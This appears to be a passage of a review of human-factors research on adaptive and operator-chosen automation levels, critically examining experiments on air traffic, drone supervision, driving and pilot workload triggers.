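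Ranks give the direction of an effect but not its size. To measure the size, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues had 204 students supervise simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 2025). For half of the students, the software found conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that were going to pass too close together, and sent one of the two up 1,000 feet. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether the aircraft would pass too close together and intervened if so. Both versions missed the same 6 of the 30 conflicts.

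Students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts the software had missed (d = 0.46, or just under half a standard deviation). An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the students had to keep aircraft 5 miles apart. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved. The students with less automation intervened more often when there was no conflict (d = 0.63).

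An adaptive system could lower the level of automation before such a failure if it could recognise when a person was likely to handle one badly. Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every three minutes and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement on ten-point scales. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A one-point rise in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40, while a one-point rise in trust raised them by a factor of 1.36.

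The effects of these signals varied between studies. An earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues used the same high level of automation and 102 students from the same university. In that experiment, extra trust slowed people down and workload made no difference. A trigger based on this result would lower the level of automation when trust rose, but the later experiment does not support doing so.

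### Switching on help when performance drops

The most direct trigger is poor performance. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested such a trigger with 16 people. Each person supervised a drone and a ground robot in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. Participants identified targets the drone found, dealt with obstacles in the robot's path and answered radio messages. They also had to press a key whenever they noticed that an icon on the map had moved. Eight icons moved in each mission, four in each half.

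Software could take over identifying targets. In the manual condition it never did. In the static condition it did so halfway through every mission, and in the adaptive condition it did so only if the person's detection rate for the first four moves was below 50 per cent. Each person completed four missions under each condition, two with an easy radio task and two with a hard one.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
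|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload as rated by participants, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People did clearly better with both kinds of automation than when working manually. With adaptive automation, they noticed about 35 per cent more icon moves than with static automation (the paper's figure of 54 per cent is an error) and rated their workload lower. Of the differences between adaptive and static automation, only the one in answers to the questions was not significant. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that adapting the help to the individual had a benefit beyond that of automation itself.

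The details of the trigger make that conclusion doubtful. The adaptive system switched on the software for everyone who had the hard radio task. It left the software off for only three people in their first mission and one in the second, all with the easy radio task. So in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, people received the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. Even perfect scores in the other four missions would have raised the adaptive average by less than four percentage points, and the actual difference was 15. Parasuraman and colleagues do not explain how the same help could have had such different effects. The difference may be due to chance, since it amounts to between two and three icon moves per person.

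The trigger fired so often because its threshold of 50 per cent detection was too high to separate people who needed help from people who didn't. In a preliminary experiment without automation, average detection had ranged from 9 to 44 per cent depending on the conditions, so most people would fall below the threshold.

Parasuraman and colleagues also report that the 13 people who received help in the first easy adaptive mission caught up with the three who did not, and they credit the automation with levelling out performance. But some levelling would have happened anyway. People who noticed two or three of the four icon moves were probably a little lucky, and those who noticed none a little unlucky, so both groups' scores should move towards the average in the second half.

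### The Air Force algorithm that rarely stepped down

It is difficult to decide when to take help away, and a trigger that only switches help on avoids this problem. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory faced it in a series of experiments, which *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises. In their simulation, one person supervises several drones, analyses the images they send back, assigns them new tasks and changes their routes.

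The system changed the level of automation for image analysis only, but it based the change on performance in five types of task. It raised the level when performance fell and was supposed to lower it again when performance was good enough, so that the person stayed involved. In the first adaptive experiment, people did better on image analysis and on other tasks than they did at a constant level. They also preferred the adaptive system and felt that it reduced their workload.

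However, the system raised the level more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that the automation already made performance good at a high level, so the test for lowering the level was harder to meet. That would happen, for example, if the test required a clear improvement on normal performance at the current level, because a person already helped by the automation has little room to improve. The system therefore tended to keep people at the level where complacency is most likely. This imbalance also means that part of the improvement may have come from having more automation rather than from having it at the right moments.

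A score achieved with the software's help measures the operator and the software together. A high score may come from an attentive operator or from one who approves whatever the software proposes. An algorithm that changes the level of automation based on this score cannot distinguish the two while the software is right, so it may miss the complacency that adaptive automation is meant to prevent.

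For the next experiment, the researchers made the test for lowering the level easier to meet than the test for raising it. This kept people at lower levels, but they were still faster and more accurate at image analysis than when the level stayed constant.

Participants' tactics can also make their performance look better than it is. Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, a master's thesis that used the same simulation, notes that the algorithm used only the time people took to finish each task. One participant in the experiment with the asymmetric rule reported rushing through the easy task of checking the drones' health before the harder image task. This kept the level of automation low and made the participant appear to be doing well while other tasks suffered.

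### Changing the level by the clock

People might have done better in these experiments simply because a change in the level of automation could rouse a bored operator, whether or not it came at a useful moment. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* with 24 people in two groups. The level changed according to the asymmetric performance rule for one group and after set periods for the other, about as often as it had in an earlier experiment with a performance trigger. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance.

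A system that changed the level of automation regardless of need did about as well as one that responded to need, which is a problem for the claim that the earlier benefits came from matching help to need. But this does not show that the trigger is unimportant. If the groups were equal in size and one really was better by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 24 people would detect the difference only about one time in five. Neither group worked at a constant level of automation, so the result also cannot show whether the changes helped anyone.

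The level also changed significantly more often in the performance group, so the groups differed in more than the trigger. The extra changes could have helped that group by rousing people, or they could have confused people and so hidden an advantage of better timing. Ruff and colleagues recommend a *yoked* design, in which each person in the clock group would receive the sequence of changes that a partner's performance had produced. Both partners would then experience the same changes at the same times, but the changes would fit the needs of only one of them.

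In *Performance-Based Adaptive Automation* (2021), Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues continued the laboratory's work on varying the trigger by comparing an algorithm that monitored two types of task with one that monitored six. They put more emphasis on which levels of automation the system moved between than on the number of tasks.

### Losing track of what the machine is doing

Each change of level also gives the operator something new to keep track of. This can lead to *mode confusion*, which is acting on a false belief about what the machine is doing. For example, an operator may wait for the software to reroute a drone when the system has just handed that job back to the operator.

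Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in which participants assigned new targets to drones and then rerouted the drones to reach them. Each task could have a low or high level of automation. Participants finished both tasks faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. Because participants had reported a fairly low workload, the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Performance on several tasks was again better when the levels were similar.

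Ruff and Calhoun take this slowdown as evidence of mode confusion when linked tasks are at different levels of automation. They warn that fine adjustments to individual tasks could cancel the benefit of automating them. The evidence is indirect, because people may know which task is automated and still need time to change from approving the machine's choices to making their own. Whatever the cause, the slowdown is a problem for adaptive automation, because a system that relieves a busy operator by automating one of two linked tasks creates the same mixture of levels.

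The second experiment also produced a clear case of complacency. When the rerouting software was highly automated and had worked correctly for a series of trials, participants missed an error it then made. With less automation, the software's reliability had less effect on their performance. In an earlier test of the simulation, people took longer to reroute drones at a high level of automation because they spent the time checking an aid they knew was imperfect.

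A trigger that people can understand may reduce the confusion. Miller compared the usual Air Force algorithm, which weighted all tasks equally, with one that gave more weight to tasks that mattered more to the mission. Overall performance did not differ significantly, but participants with the weighted version were significantly less surprised by the automation and tended to feel that changes of level matched how well they were doing. Fewer surprises should mean less mode confusion, although Miller's participants were young officers and students, for whom a surprise had less serious consequences than it would for a crew in flight.

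### Using brain signals

Brain signals change faster than performance does, and they remain available when the machine is doing the task and the person has no performance to measure. Laboratory systems by Freeman, Prinzel and others used brain activity to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control, and workload fell.

In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested adaptive automation in a realistic air traffic simulator in Toulouse. Twelve trainee controllers near the end of a three-year course wore electrode caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Most of the information about mental workload comes from two rhythms. As mental demands rise, slow *theta* waves tend to strengthen at the front of the head, and faster *alpha* waves tend to weaken further back.

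Each controller first worked an easy and a hard traffic sample of three minutes each. A statistical program learned which features of that controller's signals distinguished the two, with an average accuracy of about 75 per cent. During the test it combined these features into a workload index and averaged the index over 30 seconds. Whenever the average rose above the controller's personal threshold, the system switched on four aids. It showed only critical alerts, hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector, highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio, and drew a moving box around aircraft at risk of collision.

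All twelve controllers worked for 15 minutes with this system and 15 minutes without it, in scenarios that began with light traffic and ended with heavy. The aids came on more often in heavy traffic (p = 0.04), as Aricò and colleagues intended. Controllers responded faster with the system than without it (p = 0.045). They also rated their workload lower, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068).

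The workload index in heavy traffic was also significantly lower with the system (p = 0.04). The same index controlled the aids, which weakens this evidence. Hiding aircraft and alerts also changes what a controller sees, which could affect the alpha waves even if the work is no easier.

The experiment also had no condition in which the aids were always on. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent aids could leave controllers with too little to do, but they did not test this. A display that leaves out irrelevant aircraft might be just as useful if it were always on, and then controllers would not need to wear electrodes. Aricò and colleagues call the system adaptive automation, but the controllers made every decision themselves. Holding back minor alerts is closer to raising an alerting threshold than to changing who does the task.

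### Using the direction of gaze

A driver's gaze direction is easier to measure and interpret than brain activity, since a driver who is looking at the radio isn't looking at the road. How the car should respond is less obvious. It could take over the steering while the driver is distracted or, if it was already steering, hand the steering back to make the driver pay attention.

*Adaptive Automation: Automatically (Dis)engaging Automation During Visually Distracted Driving* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) tested two ways of switching control between driver and car, with 31 drivers in a simple simulator. The car kept to 70 kilometres an hour on an empty road with lanes 5 metres wide. Six times in each drive, a beep signalled the driver to change a CD in a player beside the screen. With *backup* automation, the driver steered, and the car took over when an eye tracker detected that the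 driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds. With *forced manual* driving, the car steered, and the driver had to take over after looking away for 1.5 seconds. In a third drive, the driver steered throughout. The distances and workload scores below are medians.

| Measure | Manual | Backup | Forced manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with automatic steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from the lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
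| Average distance while the driver was steering | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from the lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload as rated by drivers, out of 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

Forced manual driving had the best average position, because the car steered three-quarters of the time, but it also had the largest errors. Half of the drivers strayed more than 3 metres from the centre of the lane at some point, which put the middle of the car across the line. Backup automation reduced the largest error compared with both manual driving (r = 0.63) and forced manual driving (r = 0.76), both large effects. The difference in largest error between manual and forced manual driving was not significant by the strict standard Cabrall and colleagues used.

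The direction of the switch therefore mattered a great deal. Forced manual driving returned the steering to people when they were least able to steer. Yet Cabrall and colleagues found that many cars from 2017 that could steer and control their own speed also responded to an inattentive driver by handing back control. Part of the harm in the experiment, however, came from the equipment. The steering wheel did not turn while the car steered itself, so at a handover the car could suddenly follow whatever angle the wheel was at.

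A drawback of backup automation was that drivers looked away from the road more than they did when steering by themselves. They also scored slightly higher on the CD task (9.0 against 8.5 out of 10). This is *behavioural adaptation*, a change in how people act because they know a system is helping them. It did no harm in the simulator, where the automatic steering never failed and there was no other traffic, but a driver who looks away for longer depends more on automation that can fail.

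The experiment also rewarded drivers for changing the CD quickly and forbade them to do it by touch, so it probably exaggerates how much they would rely on the backup. It did not compare backup automation with automatic steering that was always on, which would have kept the car almost perfectly in its lane in this simulator. The experiment therefore supports giving a distracted driver some help rather than none, but it doesn't show that adaptive automation is better than a constant high level of automation. The car could also have warned the driver instead of taking over, as the systems in a later section do.

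### Switching on a fixed schedule

Changing the level on a schedule requires no sensor. It also lets an experimenter vary how much the machine does independently of how long it does it, whereas a trigger ties the two together. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, studied the two in combination. They started from two proposed remedies for the problems of automation: using intermediate levels to keep people involved and aware of the situation, and moving control back and forth over time to manage their workload.

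*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation that apparently describes the same experiment, reports that thirty people controlled a changing simulation while monitoring a gauge. The researchers tested five levels of automation, from batch processing, in which the person decides what to do and the machine carries it out, to full automation. The automation was on for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 per cent of the time, and people worked by hand for the rest.

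The level of automation was the main influence on performance in the main task and on situation awareness. The share of time under automation had little effect on either, but it was the main influence on how heavy the workload felt and on how well people watched the gauge, which the level hardly affected. Alternating between manual and automatic control is therefore a way to manage workload. On this evidence it does little for situation awareness, although that is one of the usual reasons for keeping people involved.

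The effects of automation level and schedule were also not additive. Batch processing gave the best overall performance of the five levels, and leaving the automation on all the time was the best schedule, but batch processing did not perform best when it was on all the time. A designer therefore cannot assume that the best level from one experiment and the best schedule from another will make the best combination.

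### How much to hand over

When a trigger fires, the system can take over all or part of the task. A partial takeover keeps the person involved, and the results of Onnasch and colleagues suggest that the person should still choose the action if a failure is a serious concern. But it also adds more levels of automation to keep track of, and it leaves the person with work to do when the trigger has indicated an overload.

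*Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, compared partial and complete handovers, each triggered by either the person's performance or the person's heart rate. Adaptive automation reduced errors overall. Three of the four combinations did about equally well, but people made about 114 per cent more errors with partial handovers triggered by heart rate than with the other combinations.

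Partial handovers worked as well as complete ones when performance was the trigger, and heart rate was not a bad trigger in itself. The combination of the two may have done poorly because heart rate is a rough guide to workload, so it sometimes triggers help late or not at all, and a partial handover then does too little to make up for the delay. Lagu's experiment did not test that explanation, but its result is a reason to choose the trigger and the amount to hand over together.

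Mode confusion may also depend on the size of each step between levels. In 2013, Ruff and Calhoun suggested that future research ask whether people would lose track less often if a system moved only between neighbouring levels, and what would count as the same level in two different tasks. For instance, if the software offers a choice of routes in one task and a choice of drones in another, people may not experience these as equal amounts of help.

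### Preventing rapid switching

A system with a single threshold can switch back and forth when the measurement hovers near that threshold. Suppose a workload index runs from 0 to 1 and the machine takes over a task when the index is above 0.5. If a person's index wavers between 0.48 and 0.52, the task could pass between the person and the machine every few seconds. The automation can make this worse by lowering the person's workload, because the index then drops below the threshold, the system hands the task back, and the workload rises again.

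One remedy is to use different thresholds for the two directions. If the machine takes over above 0.6 and hands back only below 0.4, small fluctuations don't cause a switch. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and a household thermostat uses it to keep the heating from turning on and off every minute. The drawback is that help continues for a while after the person stops needing it. The asymmetric Air Force rule also treated the two directions differently, but for another purpose. It made stepping down easier, which can increase switching if taken too far.

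Another remedy is to average the measurement over time. Aricò and colleagues chose a 30-second averaging window with the help of air traffic experts, as a compromise between following workload closely and keeping the display from changing too often. Averaging delays the response. If a controller's index jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the average takes 15 seconds to reach the threshold, which is longer than the 12.1 seconds that the students of Griffiths and colleagues lost under high automation.

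A driver who has looked away from the road may need help quickly, so Cabrall and colleagues used short delays of unequal length. The car took over the steering after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, during which it travelled about 29 metres. It gave the steering back only after the driver had looked at the road for a total of 4.5 seconds, and it restarted this count if the driver looked away for another 1.5 seconds. Quick glances between the CD player and the road therefore did not cause a change of control. A yellow bar on the dashboard announced each return of control 1.4 seconds in advance, though three drivers complained about it. Some unnecessary switches still occurred between CD tasks, perhaps because the system treated a lost eye signal as a glance away from the road.

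Parasuraman and colleagues avoided the problem by checking performance once, halfway through each mission, and leaving the software on until the end. That is safe in a five-minute mission but would be of little use over a working day. Lagu tracked whether the level of automation settled over time and found no strong evidence that it did within 30 minutes. The drives in the gaze experiment lasted about six minutes and the brain-signal scenarios lasted 15, so both may have ended before the people and the system had finished adjusting to each other.

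## Experiments in which the operator chooses the level of automation

If operators choose the level of automation themselves, designers don't have to find a reliable trigger for changing it, and a change should never surprise the operators. Operators also know things a system can't easily measure, such as what they plan to do next. And deciding what to delegate may keep them involved in the work.

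The argument for letting the system change the level of automation is that choosing takes attention, and an overloaded operator has little to spare. Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, quote a review that found substantial evidence for the benefits of adaptive automation but not of adaptable automation. However, that evidence came from comparisons with manual control and traditional automation, and only a direct comparison of adaptive with adaptable automation can show whether the system or the operator should make the change.

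### Operators against performance triggers

Kidwell and colleagues ran an experiment in 2012 using the Air Force drone simulation. In some trials, the Air Force's performance-based algorithm set the level of automation for image analysis. In others, participants could change the level at any time in an on-screen window. According to Ruff and Calhoun, participants took slightly longer to analyse the images when they set the level themselves, but did slightly better on a separate change-detection task. Kidwell and colleagues also found that choosing the level raised participants' workload and made them more confident in their decisions.

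Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating may keep people alert to unexpected events, and that image analysis was slower because participants also had to manage the level of automation. Alternatively, participants may have chosen different levels from those the algorithm would have set. At the highest level they had to respond only if they wanted to veto the software's recommendation, which would have left them more time to watch for changes.

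In a longer experiment on simulated process control, no method of changing the automation clearly led to better performance. After three hours of training, 36 people worked through a four-hour session, partly in quiet and partly in noise. One group controlled the automation themselves. For the other two groups, the system changed it in response to either events or the person's performance. People who controlled the automation managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence. People whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 12 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance.

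Melman and colleagues say the extra strain may have arisen because the performance trigger was not sensitive enough, so the system seldom adapted. The event-based system was also adaptive but did not cause the same strain, which suggests that the problem was the performance trigger rather than system control in general.

Melman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people found the system's criteria for changing the level confusing or inappropriate. The participants reported a higher workload and liked the system less than when they changed the level themselves. But people who had the choice often picked the highest level, which left them with little to do. Their lower workload may therefore have come from having more automation rather than from controlling it.

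### Brain signals and planned changes

The result was different when brain activity triggered the change in automation. In *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), participants performed flight-related tasks that included monitoring instruments, managing resources and tracking. Brain signals switched the tracking task between manual and automatic control in one experiment, while participants switched it themselves in another.

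People with the brain-based system reported less workload and knew more about the gauge settings. Those who switched the automation themselves performed worse on the resource management task. This suggests that controlling the automation took attention away from other work, as the case for system control predicts. However, the two groups came from separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

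Melman and colleagues made a closer comparison with 24 drivers in a simulator. The experiment changed the steering ratio, which is how far the front wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel, rather than the level of automation, but the question of who should make the change is the same. Slow steering makes it easier to hold a straight line at speed, while quick steering avoids large arm movements in sharp curves. The drivers travelled at a fixed 100 kilometres an hour along a 14.3-kilometre road with slower traffic to overtake, then an empty straight, then tight curves.

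Each driver completed the route four times: with slow steering throughout, with quick steering throughout, with steering that switched automatically between the two at preset places, and with buttons for switching the steering themselves. On the drive with buttons, an arrow on the dashboard advised drivers to switch at the same preset places.

Drivers did better with either kind of switching than with a fixed setting that was wrong for the road. In the curves, they kept to their lane better and reported less effort when the car switched for them. One driver with the buttons took all the curves with slow steering. The others usually had to decide and press a button between curves. They made 5.5 switches on average, while the car made three.

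The automatic car had no such advantage in effort during overtaking, perhaps because it changed the steering while drivers were still weaving through traffic. Overall workload scores did not differ significantly either.

Melman and colleagues had designed the road and chosen in advance where the system would switch, so it had an almost ideal trigger. Even so, 13 drivers preferred to switch for themselves and 11 preferred the car to do it. Opinions of the automatic system were also more divided. Twelve drivers ranked it first of the four arrangements, but ten ranked it third or fourth, while only four ranked their own switching that low. The buttons let drivers who disliked quick steering avoid it, which some may value more than a better position in the lane.

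### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the quality of the triggers. Operator control compared well with triggers that fired too rarely or that people did not understand, and badly with a trigger that the experimenters had placed in the right spots on a known road. Each experiment compares one trigger with one group of people, so a better trigger or better-trained people could reverse the result.

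Whether choosing a level is worthwhile also depends on how often the best level changes. Suppose that choosing takes five seconds of attention and that the better level saves two seconds on each image. Choosing then saves time overall only if the level remains suitable for at least three images. Operator control should therefore work best in tasks with long, distinct phases, such as the climb and cruise of an airliner, and worst when demands change every few seconds.

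The experiments also measured different things. In the drone simulation, people were slower at a task when they, rather than the system, chose its level of automation, but they were better at noticing changes elsewhere. Measuring only speed would have made system control look better. "Awareness" meant detecting changes in one experiment and knowing gauge settings in another, and a person can be good at one and poor at the other.

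Designers can also make it quicker to choose the level of automation. Ruff and Calhoun describe an Air Force project, FLEX-IT, in which a drone operator can switch between flying by hand and calling a "play", a spoken command that starts the planning of a series of automated tasks. Nineteen drone operators who saw a demonstration gave it encouraging ratings. In a later trial, pilots and video-game players used a version for several drones during 90-minute sessions, and their comments showed that its flexibility and usability needed improvement.

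One intermediate level in this project lets the operator sketch a drone's next manoeuvres with the stick and throttle. In a small experiment, people usually sketched a path in less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun estimate that sketching would take about 90 per cent less attention than flying the path by hand. In 2022, Calhoun argued for adaptable automation. None of these trials compared letting the operator choose the level with a system that changed it by itself, so although they show that delegation can be quick, whether people will delegate at the right time remains untested.

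### Suggestions that the operator approves

A system can detect the need for a change in the level of automation and let the operator decide whether to make it. Operators then don't have to monitor their own workload and aren't surprised by changes, but the system still interrupts them with a question when they are busy.

*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), written for NASA, tested several ways of sharing the decision about when to automate between the operator and the computer. In the first of two experiments, 17 students kept the water in two reservoirs between set limits, reset any of four gauges that rose too high, and clicked on a bar whenever it turned red. The computer could take over the gauges. In one condition, the students decided when it would. In the others, it took over when their performance fell below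 a standard, and either the student or the computer decided when to return to manual control.

Students who made all the decisions about the automation used it little. They caught 86 per cent of the high gauge readings, compared with 95 per cent when the computer started the automation based on performance in all the tasks and the student ended it. Students controlled the reservoirs about equally well under both arrangements.

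The extra automation came with more mode errors, which here were attempts to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling. Students made such an error on 1.4 per cent of the screen updates under automation when they did all the switching. The rate was 6.1 per cent when the computer only started the automation and 9.4 per cent when the computer both started and ended it. Students evidently lost track of the mode more often when the computer changed it, even though a tone and a message announced the change.

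The students were reluctant to use automation partly because of the scoring. They earned points for gauges they reset themselves but none for those the computer reset. By this measure, students in full control did best, with 1,714 points against 1,367 for the arrangement that caught 95 per cent of the readings. When Montgomery added points for the computer's estimated resets, the totals were almost equal, at 1,872 and 1,869.

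In the second experiment, with 18 students, the computer sounded a tone when it determined that a change was due, and the student pressed a key to make it. If the student ignored the signal, the display changed from white to blue, then green, yellow and red. Students made proportionally fewer mode errors with this arrangement than when the computer started the automation itself.

The signals told students when to take the gauges back, while students in the comparison condition had to work that out for themselves. The students who received signals may have kept better track because of this reminder rather than because they pressed the key to give approval.

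Montgomery also varied how soon the computer acted. Students scored 1,377 points when it acted as soon as performance crossed the limit, and 1,577 when it waited for performance to keep declining over two more screen updates. Waiting reduced the use of automation, so some of the difference is again due to the scoring. It also reduced mode errors but made performance on the secondary tasks slightly worse.

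Clamann's (2003) master's thesis, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, compared suggestions with orders more directly. Forty people with no air traffic control experience handled simulated traffic while watching a gauge. When their performance on the gauge showed that they were overloaded, the computer either suggested automating part of the traffic task or imposed the change. Each person who received automation worked under both arrangements.

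During the automated periods, people handled traffic significantly better when the computer had suggested the automation. There was no sign that suggestions did harm when the automation took over mental work such as analysis and decisions. Clamann had expected them to, because considering a suggestion is itself mental work.

These experiments do not prove that suggestions give better results overall, though. A person who can decline a suggestion will tend to accept it when automation seems useful, whereas an order takes effect whether or not automation is useful at the time. Comparing only the automated periods therefore favours suggestions. A fairer comparison would cover the whole session, including the periods after people had declined help they needed.

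### The US Army's experiment with pilots

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues) reports a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory experiment that tested suggestions on experienced pilots and varied whether the system showed the reasons for them. The 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four cockpit-like tasks at once on a desktop computer: responding to warning lights, tuning radios on instruction, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks. The software could take over any of these tasks and perform it about as well as a novice or slightly better.

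The trigger was a mathematical model of workload, not a sensor. The laboratory had calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of task demands, and the software had data on upcoming demands, so it could show workload over the previous ten seconds and predict it for the next five. When workload crossed an upper limit, the software selected the task whose automation would reduce workload the most. When workload fell below a lower limit, it selected a task to return to the pilot.

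Each pilot worked for ten minutes under each of four arrangements. When handovers were *voluntary*, a switch on the screen changed colour to suggest one and the pilot decided whether to make it. When they were *forced*, the software made the handover and the pilot could neither prevent nor reverse it. With *transparent* automation, a panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that would cause a change. With *opaque* automation, the pilot saw only the switches.

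Vogl and colleagues expected both suggestions and visible reasons to help. They conclude that suggestions improved situation awareness (p < 0.001) and trust (p = 0.002) but had no significant effect on workload (p = 0.205). They also conclude that showing the reasons raised workload (p = 0.002) and worsened situation awareness (p = 0.005). They advise hiding the reasons by default during operations and letting pilots approve each handover.

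The averages in their own results contradict part of this. The table shows them with higher figures meaning better performance, except for workload.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at multitasking | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Score for radio task | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
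| Understanding of the situation, out of 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Prediction of what comes next, out of 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload as rated by pilots, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Pilots who could see the reasons were better at multitasking, responding to the lights and predicting what would happen, and all three differences were statistically significant. Only their understanding of the current situation was worse. Their ratings of their workload hardly changed.

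A misreading of the scores could explain the contradiction. Before the analysis, the team reversed the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload, but it then seems to have read higher numbers as better performance. If the printed averages are right, the experiment gives no good reason to hide the system's reasoning from pilots. The transparent panel also let pilots adjust how the software made its decisions, so any benefit may have come from that control as well as from the explanation.

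The evidence for suggestions is sounder. Pilots' understanding scores averaged 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones, and their radio scores were much higher with voluntary handovers. But the test of understanding included recalling which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which is easier for someone who operated the switches. Pilots were slightly worse at reporting the immediate state of the displays when handovers were voluntary (0.56, compared with 0.64 when forced).

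Vogl and colleagues infer trust mainly from where pilots looked. Pilots spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they had approved the handover than when it was forced. This could equally be a sign of complacency, since the automation was right only about 80 per cent of the time. The pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between voluntary and forced handovers.

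Forced handover was also an unusually strict alternative, since many systems that act by themselves let the operator take the task back. The experiment did not test that arrangement, or one in which pilots had to choose without any suggestion. Its results support asking a pilot rather than overruling one, but they cannot separate the benefit of the suggestion from the benefit of being free to refuse it.

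### Choosing how much explanation to see

Vogl and colleagues propose showing a system's reasons on request. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025). Students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 150 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, which could change with weather and other conditions. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 80 per cent of the time.

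The basic display showed how heavily the software weighted each factor. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores, so a careful student could find its mistakes. Every student used the basic display on some missions and the fuller display on others, and chose freely between them on the rest. Tatasciore and colleagues expected people who had asked for an explanation to read it more carefully.

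Students asked for the fuller display on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment (73 participants) and 43 per cent in the second (88 participants). Individuals differed widely, and in the second experiment 21 students never asked for it while 12 always did. In the first, students asked for it on missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9). Raising the stakes made no difference to how often they asked, although a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus.

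Having the choice did not help participants tell good advice from bad in either experiment. In the first, students accepted 91 per cent of correct recommendations with the choice and 88 per cent with only the basic display. But they were also more inclined to agree with the software in general, and no better at rejecting its mistakes. They rated their workload higher with the choice, even though that part of the session was half as long as the part without it. Workload did not differ significantly in the second experiment.

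This is a weak test of choice, because the fuller display did not significantly improve overall accuracy even when everyone had to use it. If an explanation doesn't help, choosing when to see it can't help much. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these experiments with their earlier ones, the fuller display did improve accuracy, mainly because people accepted more good advice. Students also improved with practice, and in the last third of the second experiment, those who always had the fuller display did clearly better than those who had only the basic display (d = 0.60). Those with a choice did not differ significantly from either group.

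The students sensibly asked for more information on harder decisions, but they may still have asked too rarely. The experiments cannot show whether they did, because requests were more common on the hard missions, where mistakes were also more likely.

### Whether people choose the level that suits them

Adaptable automation works best if people pick the level at which they perform best. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, examined this with students who judged how long signals lasted. The signals were lines shown on a screen for an eighth or a quarter of a second, and short or slightly longer tones in their earphones. A machine that was right 90 per cent of the time could help them. From 303 students, the researchers selected those who scored high or low on a questionnaire about attentional control, the ability to focus attention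 and shift it between tasks.

Thirty-six students could change the level of automation as often as they liked. They could work alone, answer first and then see the machine's answer, split the work with the machine, or have the machine answer while they vetoed its mistakes. Another 32 students had to stay at one level, either answering first or vetoing.

The students without a choice did better. Their average d-prime was 2.84 for the tones and 1.37 for the lines, compared with 2.16 and 1.14 for those with a choice. Thropp and colleagues suggest that choosing took effort, that people failed to recognise when they needed help, or that they preferred a less effective way of working.

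The comparison is not quite fair, because it is between two experiments and because the figures for students with a choice include answers they gave before the machine's help, while the other figures include only final answers. The machine's own accuracy provides stronger evidence. The machine was right on 90 per cent of both targets and non-targets, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 2.6. A student could have matched this by choosing the veto level and never intervening, but when students with a choice had to judge lines and tones together, they reached only 1.25 on the lines, even with the machine's help.

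Even the students assigned to the veto level averaged only 2.27 across the tasks, so some of them must have overruled correct answers. People who choose a high level of automation must therefore also know when not to overrule it. Participants said they generally trusted their own decisions, which was a mistake for the lines.

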